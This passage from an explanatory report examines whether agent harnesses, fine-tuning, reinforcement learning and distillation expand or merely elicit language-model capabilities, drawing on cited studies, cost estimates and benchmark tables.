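The paper's experiments with student models tested whether training could transfer the harness's advantage into the weights. With small networks that solved box-pushing puzzles, a same-sized student still performed well below its teacher, even when trained on twenty times as many records of the harness at work.

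Gai, Block and Risteski then tried Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths, using a harness that has the model write many solutions and merge them in stages. The model solved 43.6% of the problems with 85 calls per problem, and about 31% with a single call. Student models of the same size levelled off at about 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter student did better than Qwen3-1.7B in the harness.

The maths result is weaker evidence of expansion than the proof. It compares 85 calls with one, but not with 85 separate attempts and a good way of choosing among them, so the harness may only have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

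### Whether the two studies conflict

Kim and colleagues found mostly elicitation on static tasks and little expansion on hard questions, while Gai, Block and Risteski proved that a harness can expand what a model computes. These findings are compatible because the proof shows only that there are tasks where a harness can do this. It does not establish how common those tasks are, or that an automatic search will find the right harness for them. In the route-finding example, people supplied a correct search procedure, and the model's part was so simple that ordinary software could have done it.

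The proof also doesn't cover most of the tasks that Kim and colleagues tested. Naming the charges in a legal case does not require a long search through intermediate states. HotpotQA questions need only a few steps, and the basic harness already calls the model several times, so the study compared one harness with another rather than with a single pass. Kim and colleagues limited the HotpotQA harnesses to four model calls and two searches, but when they raised both limits to twelve, the share of questions solved in 128 attempts stayed at about 87%.

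For current models, the proof's most restrictive assumption is a short chain of thought. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they can do some of the searching themselves. Gai, Block and Risteski saw this on arithmetic problems that took 20 steps. A small model trained to write out only a few of the steps did far worse alone than in a harness, but one that wrote out at least 19 did as well alone as in a harness. But a long enough search exceeds the length of text a model can handle. For a 4-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs, the full record of a 40-call harness came to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's limit.

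In both studies, a larger model could do what a smaller model did with a better harness. Kim and colleagues also found their limits using only one search method, a few benchmarks and fairly small models. Wang and colleagues found much larger gains with stronger models on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. They compared an agent that could rewrite its harness while it played with one whose harness stayed the same, allowing each 2,000 actions. Rewriting the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3% to 77.5%. When the agent could change only its memory, it scored 59.3%, so the tools and procedures it wrote for itself added a further 18 points.

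Some of this gain is efficiency on games the agent could already play, because the score also rewards solving a level in fewer moves. But the agent also seems to solve some tasks it couldn't solve before. On the game TR87, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8% to 100%, and it scored no more than 11.8% in any other setup. On BP35, neither model got above 9% with any harness.

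## Whether harness gains run out without a stronger model

Better harnesses have made existing models more reliable and have sometimes let them solve new tasks. These gains may run out if nobody trains a stronger model, but people who expect this can mean three different things:

- A better harness adds less to a stronger model than to a weaker one.
- Each new harness for the same model adds less than the last.
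- Harnesses improve mainly because stronger models write them.

Any one of these could be true while the others are false. They lead to different predictions about what would happen if every developer stopped training but people kept improving harnesses for existing models.

### Whether stronger models gain less

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had coding agents build the same web service ten times with a special harness and ten times without it. The special harness added specifications, examples and tools that let the agent test its code as it worked. Without it, the agents still had an ordinary coding harness (OpenAI's Codex for GPT-6 Sol). Jain ran 178 acceptance tests on each finished service and counted it as a success only if it passed them all.

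GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model, succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the special harness, which made each Sol run about seven times as expensive. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and in all 10 with it. A Luna run with the harness cost $0.27, a third less than a Sol run without it ($0.41). Because Sol already succeeded every time without the harness, this task was too easy to show whether the harness could help Sol succeed more often. On a harder service, Sol might have gained as much as Luna did on this one.

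In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) reanalysed a broader comparison by the software company Ramp. Ramp ran coding models both in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one that could only run shell commands. The table shows the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least, ordered by their score on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability.

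| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

The two strongest models in the table lost almost nothing or gained. Across the 13 models that micjm plotted, ability accounts for about 30% of the variation in the losses. If there were no relationship, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same ability score, yet one lost less than a point and the other almost ten. Training in the developer's own harness may explain some of this variation, since two of the three models with the largest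 losses come from OpenAI.

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models in a minimal harness, which had a single tool for running commands, and in harnesses that an automated process had improved for each benchmark. None of the test tasks were used to improve the harnesses.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 76.0% → 77.0% | 83.0% → 84.0% |
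| Operating applications (AppWorld) | 75.0% → 91.1% | 96.4% → 94.6% |
| Planning chemical reactions (USPTO) | 31.0% → 56.0% | 50.0% → 66.0% |

On average, the improved harnesses raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 14 points and Sol's by 5, though Sol started higher on every benchmark. About two thirds of that difference comes from AppWorld, where Sol had little room to improve. It solved 54 of the 56 test scenarios with the original harness and 53 with the improved one.

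### How a ceiling makes gains look smaller

A model that starts at 96% can gain at most 4 points, even with a perfect harness. To compare gains from different starting points, *HarnessOpt-Bench* divides each gain by the room left above the starting score:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

Applying this to three comparisons of a weaker and a stronger model changes how to interpret them. The first is the chemistry benchmark above. The second comes from *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), in which a harness developed for a Qwen model also helped Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which five models wrote harnesses for two weaker ones. The tests were theory-of-mind questions, about what the people in a story know, believe or want.

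| Comparison | Model | Before | After | Points gained | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, chemistry | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0% | 56.0% | 25.0 | 36% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 66.0% | 16.0 | 32% |
| *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* | Qwen | 29.2% | 78.0% | 48.8 | 69% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 93.6% | 9.2 | 59% |
| Qian and colleagues, theory of mind | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 75.0% | 26.2 | 51% |
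| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1% | 87.1% | 11.0 | 46% |

The weaker model gained 1.6 to 5.3 times as many points as the stronger one, but its normalised gain was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large. The stronger model's gains therefore look smaller in these comparisons mostly because it had few failures left to fix.

The normalised gain is often closer to what matters to a user. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 9-point gain cut its failure rate from 15.6% to 6.4%, so a user who has to fix every failure would have less than half as many to fix. But normalised gains can also mislead, because a strong model's remaining failures may be on the hardest tasks, or on faulty ones that no harness can solve, like those in Terminal-Bench.

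A harness can even lower a model's score when that score is already near the maximum. In Qian and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 98% on one of the four sets of questions and dropped to 96% on average. Each of the five models wrote harnesses that lowered Gemini's score on at least one set. GPT-5.4 mini, which started much lower, didn't get worse on any set.

Gains also look larger for weak models when the harness does the task itself. If a program takes every model to 100%, the model that started lowest gains the most, even though the program would work as well with no model. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this on a simulated household game, where automatically evolved harnesses brought five Qwen models to 100%, with gains of 38 to 100 points. For the two smallest models, the harness had become a fixed program that never called the model.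 Ding and colleagues attributed 98% of the five models' gains to overfitting, in which the harness exploits patterns specific to the benchmark.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from real software projects, Ding and colleagues found less overfitting but still some sign that gains shrink as models get stronger. One search method raised the scores of two older Qwen models by 27 and 33 points, but raised the newer Qwen3.6-27B's by only 8, and that model then did worse than before on tasks not used in the search. Another method added nothing to Claude Opus 4.8's score. Because the methods differed, the models' strength may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

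### A harder set of questions

GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, is a useful check because its questions vary in difficulty. They require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses. The first was a simple loop that alternated between thinking and acting. The second had the model write a complete plan before acting. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, using the same model for all three roles. Starace had published predictions in advance, including that stronger models would depend less on the choice of harness.

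The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst harnesses. It excludes runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrank from Anthropic's smallest model to its largest, as Starace had predicted. On the harder ones, Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, had the largest gap, scoring 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This is what one would expect if Opus only seemed not to benefit from the harness because the easier questions left it little room to improve. GPT-5.5, however, depended little on the harness at either level.

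The evidence for the 28-point gap has weaknesses. If the runs affected by the fault count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points, less than Haiku's 20. The simple loop also had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Those two harnesses had identical tools and improved Opus's chances over the simple loop by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace had also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and a planning harness may add less to a model that already plans in its own reasoning.

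A weak model may also be unable to use an elaborate harness. With the harness that separates planning from execution, Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested seven models and found that mid-range models gained the most from evolving harnesses and the weakest gained the least.

Together, these studies support only a modest version of the claim. Stronger models gain fewer points from a harness on tasks they already do well, and Ramp's data suggest that the best coding models need little from a harness designed for them. On harder tasks, the gains do not consistently decline.

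If every developer stopped training on the same day, this kind of shrinkage would affect which models gained, but it would not slow progress from year to year, because no stronger models would arrive. Cheap models would catch up with the best ones on routine work, as Luna did with Sol in Jain's experiment. People would save money on that work, while the best models' gains would have to come from tasks they still often fail.

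### One model under successive harnesses

A long record of one model's scores as its harnesses improved would most directly show whether gains level off. Developers usually move on to a newer model within months, so the available records are short. The table shows three, two from results described earlier and one that Starace cites from a 2025 forecasting study.

| Model and benchmark | Period | Scores in successive harnesses |
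|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 2024 to 2025 | 33% with little work on the harness, 62.2% with a lot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | February to March 2026 | 58.0% in Claude Code, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, 76.4% after an automated search |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | July to October 2026 | 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with its reasoning retained, 100% in harnesses designed for the games |

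Opus 4.6's scores level off, rising almost 17 points and then less than 2. Sol's gains grew from 25 points to more than 60, bringing it to the maximum score, but only in harnesses designed for these games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a large gain, but Anthropic released two sets of weights under that name in 2024, so better weights may explain part of it.

Automated harness searches provide longer series of results, measured in rounds of revision instead of months. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, followed small Qwen models on a travel-planning benchmark. The model looks up flights, hotels and distances and writes a multi-day plan, which a program scores from 0 to 1. In each round, a stronger model, Kimi K3, proposed two changes to the harness, and the system kept the better one if it passed a set of checks.

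After 13 rounds, the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model had risen from 0.156 to 0.292. On tasks outside the search it gained almost as much. An unfinished plan scores zero, so the average score is

score = share of runs that deliver a plan × average quality of the delivered plans

The share of runs that delivered a plan rose from 59% to 88%, and the average quality of those plans rose from 0.266 to 0.332. If every run had delivered a plan of that quality, the score would have been 0.332, only 0.04 higher. Raising it further would have required better plans, and the harness had done little to improve plan quality. On tasks where the model delivered a plan both with the final harness and with no harness, quality differed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

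The share of runs that got stuck repeating the same call or used up nearly all their steps fell from 64% to 37%. But the share that failed with a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, because many runs that would once have got stuck now finished with an inadequate plan.

The 9-billion-parameter model already delivered a plan in 97% of runs, so nearly all the room for improvement was in the quality of its plans. Its average quality score rose from 0.309 to 0.392 over five rounds, in which the system accepted three of ten proposed changes. A harness can therefore improve the plans, but a quarter of the runs still ended with a poor one. When Tian and colleagues trained a small adapter for this model on its own best runs, that share fell to 5–7%. The model could learn to avoid most of the poor plans, but the search had not found a harness that achieved this with the original weights.

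The way the search was run may partly explain this result. The reports Kimi K3 received focused on how the harness's rules were working and didn't summarize why plans scored badly. With better reports, it might have found changes that improved the plans. Tian and colleagues also ran the search with other models, for a total of nine series on eight models. Five series gained between 0.05 and 0.14, and three gained nothing.

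Searches on stronger models have also levelled off quickly. In *HarnessX* (2026), GPT-5.4 started at about 45% on SWE-bench Verified, reached 63.6% in the third round and fell to 50.9% by the fifth. A developer could keep the third version, but the next two rounds found nothing better. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports that ten rounds on DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to improve on its starting score of 70.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The paper attributes this to stronger models needing less help from a harness. But the search tried only one new harness per round and started from Terminus 2, which was already well developed.

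Real gains may level off sooner than these curves suggest. Ding and colleagues examined 21 cases in which a search had clearly raised the score on the tasks it used. On average, they attributed at least 54% of the gain to overfitting and another 14% to extra inference that the original harness could also have used. The rest is the most that could carry over to other tasks.

Harnesses from very different sources also tend to get similar scores. When Xu had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite its own harness in three independent runs, the final versions averaged 60.2%, 60.7% and 61.0% across five benchmarks, about the same as Codex. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested three established harnesses on seven models and found no consistent winner. Averaged over four of the models, Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model far more text at every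 step. The model's own limits are a more likely reason for the similar scores than nearly solved benchmarks, because Sol still failed around 40% of the work in Xu's benchmarks with each version.

However, a harness that has stopped improving on familiar tasks can still improve quickly on new ones. After five rounds on those benchmarks, Xu ran two more on a benchmark that includes tasks with images. Sol gained another 10 points on the image tasks and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 17, mostly because the new harnesses changed how the models viewed images. The first five benchmarks had created little need for this change. Sol's rise on ARC-AGI-3 was similar because the games were a new kind of task that existing harnesses handled badly.

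If all training stopped, gains on a fixed model would probably come in bursts. Each time people applied the model to a new kind of work, they would find the harness's most damaging faults fairly quickly, and progress would then slow. Coding has already been through much of this process, while many other occupations have had far less attention. The total gain could keep growing for years as people worked through those occupations, but each kind of work would eventually run into failures that only better weights could fix.

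### Whether better harnesses need stronger writers

If writing better harnesses required a stronger model, a halt in training would also slow progress from model-written harnesses. Testing whether it does requires changing the model that writes the harness while keeping the model that uses it fixed.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* tests how well models can improve a harness, using four benchmarks. The model writing the harness gets a simple version, some practice tasks and a limited number of test runs, then submits one final version for tasks it has not seen. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the simple harness scored 34.1%. Five successive GPT models were tested as writers, while the model answering the questions stayed the same. Each writer achieved a larger gain than the one before. The normalised gain rose from 0.03 for the oldest to 0.49 for the newest, which corresponds to scores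 of about 36% and 66%.

Five Claude Opus writers achieved normalised gains between 0.37 and 0.59, but the gains did not rise with every release. On Terminal-Bench, the best writer achieved a normalised gain of only 0.29, and the weakest writers' gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The simple harnesses were deliberately unpolished, so a writer would probably add less to a harness that engineers had already refined.

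Qian and colleagues found an even wider spread among writers. Each writer could look at 195 of the theory-of-mind questions with their answers, then submitted a harness for the full set. The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's average accuracy with harnesses from different writers.

| Who wrote the harness | GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harness | 48.8% |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini itself | 68.1% |
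| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| People | 93.9% |

GPT-5.4 mini gained 19 points from harnesses it wrote for itself, and another 19 from those written by GPT-5.5. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness, so on these questions a good harness helped more than a larger model. The best harnesses relied heavily on ordinary software. On one of the four question sets, the software often worked out the answer from whether a character had seen something happen, instead of leaving it to the model. This is a legitimate way to answer such questions, but it would not work for tasks that are hard to reduce to rules.

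A writer can also improve without any change to its weights. Claude Opus 4.7's harnesses gained more than 14 points when it reasoned for longer while writing them. But the number of times a writer tested its harness on the practice questions had almost no relation to the final score. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, however, many writers used up their allowance of test runs, so a larger allowance might have helped them. The writer's own harness also made a difference. On OfficeQA, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a normalised gain of 0.49 in Codex and 0.29 in OpenCode.

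Other studies found that gains depended less on having a strong model write the harness. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* reports that changes written by weak and strong models brought similar gains. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models revised their own harnesses on three benchmarks each, and all nine combinations scored higher on tasks not used in the search. GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. In the ARC-AGI-3 study described earlier, two weaker OpenAI models gained no more from harnesses written by Sol than from those they had written themselves.

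These results are compatible if a harness has both obvious and subtle faults. Most models can add a missing retry rule or fix an output format after reading a few failed runs. Working out the structure of a task and turning it into a program takes more ability, as the best writers did with the theory-of-mind questions. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results for GPT-5.4 mini, which found half of GPT-5.5's improvement by itself.

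People also improve harnesses, and in some areas they still do it better than models. On theory-of-mind questions, a harness designed by people scored 93.9%, while the best single harness written by a model scored 91.2%. If new models stopped arriving every few months, engineers could also work on the same ones for longer instead of repeatedly adapting their harnesses to the next release.

If all models stopped improving, developers could still have the best existing ones rewrite the many product harnesses that no strong model has tried to improve. They could also pay for more reasoning and give those models better tools. But they would lose the improvement that has come with new releases. On OfficeQA, that improvement took the GPT models from almost no gain to closing half of the remaining gap. Without new models, better automatic harnesses would eventually have to come from better search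 methods, more inference and what engineers learned from using the same models.

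## Fine-tuning open models and distillation

A small change to a model's weights can fix some failures that a harness can't, as Tian and colleagues found when they trained an adapter for travel planning. Anyone with suitable computers can make such changes to an open-weight model, whose weights are public, but only the developer of a closed model can change its weights directly.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

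Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new examples. Someone who wants a model for customer support downloads the weights and collects a few thousand questions with good answers. The training software then adjusts every weight so that the model gives a higher probability to each token in those answers. It also stores the latest correction to each weight and averages of past corrections, often at higher precision than the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model.

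Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far less memory. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Each matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

new output = Wx + (α ÷ r) × B(Ax)

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, called the rank, is small. The scaling factor α is fixed, and training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

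If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes that a user can add the finished adapter into W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. A company can instead keep one copy of the original on a server and load a different adapter for each customer. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models by 2023.

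LoRA saves less computation than memory, because every token still has to pass through the frozen weights. It mainly avoids calculating updates to those weights, which is about a third of the work in full fine-tuning, so it needs about 4N operations per token instead of 6N.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data contained more information than the adapter could hold. The company sells a fine-tuning service, so it has an interest in LoRA doing well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Models that score equally on the task they were tuned for may therefore behave differently on other tasks.

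### What a fine-tuning run costs

By the 6ND rule, full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Originally training the model on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning it. That figure is realistic, since Epoch AI lists estimates of 4.2 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for several large open models released between July 2025 and January 2026. Using an adapter would reduce the compute for fine-tuning to about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

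The full run would take about 290 chip-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and would cost less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour. Collecting a billion tokens of good examples could easily cost more than the training.

### Reinforcement learning on a narrow task

Fine-tuning on examples requires someone to supply good answers. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to check the model's own answers, such as a known solution to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common version of the method:

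1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. Software gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The strength of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

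If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying this method to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using questions with checkable answers, mostly in maths, programming and logic. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model through more conventional post-training, and with R1, for which DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning with training on examples.

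| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero was much better than V3 at maths and much worse at following instructions. The base model had scored 58.6% on IFEval, so the narrow training had removed some of its original ability to follow instructions. The extra training stages used for R1 restored it.

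Reinforcement learning also costs much more than a typical fine-tuning run, because the model has to generate every answer it learns from. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, which took 101,000 chip-hours, or about $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is nearly 350 times the 290 chip-hours in the example above, but still far less than the base model cost.

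Adapters suit reinforcement learning well. In Thinking Machines Lab's maths experiments, they matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company's explanation is that the adapter has little to learn, because each answer receives only one reward, which carries about one bit of information. Training on one maths dataset used about 320,000 answers, and so supplied about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters.

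### Distillation step by step

Distillation is usually a cheaper way to give a small model the same skill. The basic method has three steps:

1. A strong model, the teacher, answers a large number of prompts, often several times each.
2. Software or people remove the bad answers.
3. The smaller student model trains on the remaining answers, learning to predict each token as it would with any other text.

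DeepSeek used an intermediate version of R1 to write the reasoning examples for its distilled models of January 2025. It kept only correct answers and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. Adding about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks brought the total to 804,745, averaging 5,355 tokens each. DeepSeek then trained six existing open models on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

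| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

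OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, scored 9.3% on the AIME 2024 maths problems and 49.9% on the science questions. Even the smallest student did much better than GPT-4o in maths, but it did much worse in science. None of the students matched R1 on any of the three tests.

The whole collection contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained each student on it two or three times over. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that took

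6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8.6 to 12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The teacher uses 37 billion parameters per token, so writing 4.3 billion tokens took about another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It also wrote an unknown number of rejected answers, but the total is still probably about a thousandth of the compute used to train a large open model. DeepSeek reports that creating the collection took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

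DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. The teacher's answers gave the student complete solutions that it would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

### Letting the student make its own mistakes

A student that trains only on a teacher's answers never sees what to do after an error of its own. If it makes a mistake early in a long solution, it may end up in a situation that none of its examples covered. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a method that addresses this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. The penalty for a token is

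penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gives a token a 60% chance and the teacher gives it 6%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. In one example, a small model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic, ignoring that the ice would melt. The highest penalties fell on the phrases that began this line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed from what came before.

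Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to improve an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on 400,000 prompts answered by a larger model. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 60% to 70% with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Extrapolating from a trend, the company estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 30 times as much compute, including the compute to generate the answers. Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. Its student model started at 55.0% and reached 74.4% after 1,800 chip-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning.

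The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which anyone can get from an open model. A closed model that returns only text can be a teacher only in the ordinary way, with the student trained on the text it generates. According to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, the token-by-token penalty is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

Distillation can also make a model cheaper to use rather than more capable. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them per token. The teacher was a version of the same model that reasoned more briefly. The student learned to write shorter reasoning without losing performance, and the training needed no reward for correct answers. The experiment ran on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Because users pay for the tokens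 a model writes, shorter reasoning adds value even if the model's scores don't change.

### Specialist gains and forgetting

Thinking Machines Lab also tried to turn Qwen3-8B into an assistant that could answer questions about the company's internal documents. The original model's answers were only guesses. The company trained one version on the documents alone and another on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% general conversations. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher to restore what the second version had lost in training.

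| Version | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on the 70/30 mixture | 36% | 79% |
| Mixture, then distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the score on company questions but nearly halved the score for following instructions. No proportion of conversations in the training mix prevented this loss entirely. Training an adapter instead taught the model less about the company and still made it forget some of its earlier training. The last step restored nearly all of the lost ability while keeping the new knowledge.

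Even the best version got more than half of the company questions wrong. Retrieval may be the better choice for facts that change often. Fine-tuning is more useful for behaviour that is hard to put into instructions or that the model must show on every task. A company can also combine the two by fine-tuning a model to make better use of retrieved documents.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new

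R1-Zero's rise in accuracy could come from elicitation, expansion or both. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better in a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved some problems that the trained ones never did. The paper concludes that the base models already contained all of the trained models' lines of reasoning.

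*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this finding for the standard method but argues that ordering the training problems into a curriculum can extend the range of problems a model solves beyond the base model's, even when both get many attempts. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one group of 16 answers in 600 will include a right one. The problems that most require new reasoning therefore give the model almost nothing to learn from. A curriculum starts with problems the model has a realistic chance of solving, so that it can succeed on those first.

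An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab supports the view that standard reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities. The company trained a base model on maths by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into an untouched copy of the base model. The copy matched the trained model in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. In another test, the copy came close to the trained model's maths score after 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem. A model cannot learn much mathematics from one problem, so the base model probably already had most of the abilities it needed and only had to learn to use them.

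If this is right, the starting model matters a great deal. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, while larger models improved substantially. A later experiment succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in maths. It scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own ordinary fine-tuned version. The maths training had probably made right answers frequent enough for reinforcement learning to work.

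### Whether students can exceed their teachers

Distillation transfers a strong model's abilities to cheaper models, and a student model can combine the abilities of several teachers. If one teacher is best at maths and another at programming, their student could score higher overall than either. But the best available teacher for each kind of task still seems to limit how well a student can do it, and that limit would not rise without new teachers.

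New teachers have helped. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated R1 and used it to train a student based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The student scored 86% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for the original R1, released four months earlier. The student also started from a newer base model, so the teacher doesn't account for all of the gain. But a teacher with a higher score is not always enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that a teacher must offer abilities the student has not already met in training, and must reason in a way compatible with the student's.

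Filtering a teacher model's answers can let a student outperform the teacher. Suppose the teacher has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set. If it tries each problem 16 times, it has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one right answer per problem. If a checker keeps only the right answers, the training data will contain a solution to nearly every problem, and a student trained on it may succeed more than 30% of the time.

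DeepSeek used the collection of 804,745 examples to retrain its base model as well as the six smaller ones. The retrained base model was the same size as its teacher, the version of R1 that had written the reasoning examples. It solved 33.2% of hard programming problems, compared with the teacher's 30.4%, although the other data in the collection may have contributed to the improvement. On problems of medium difficulty, it solved 81.4% and the teacher solved 81.8%.

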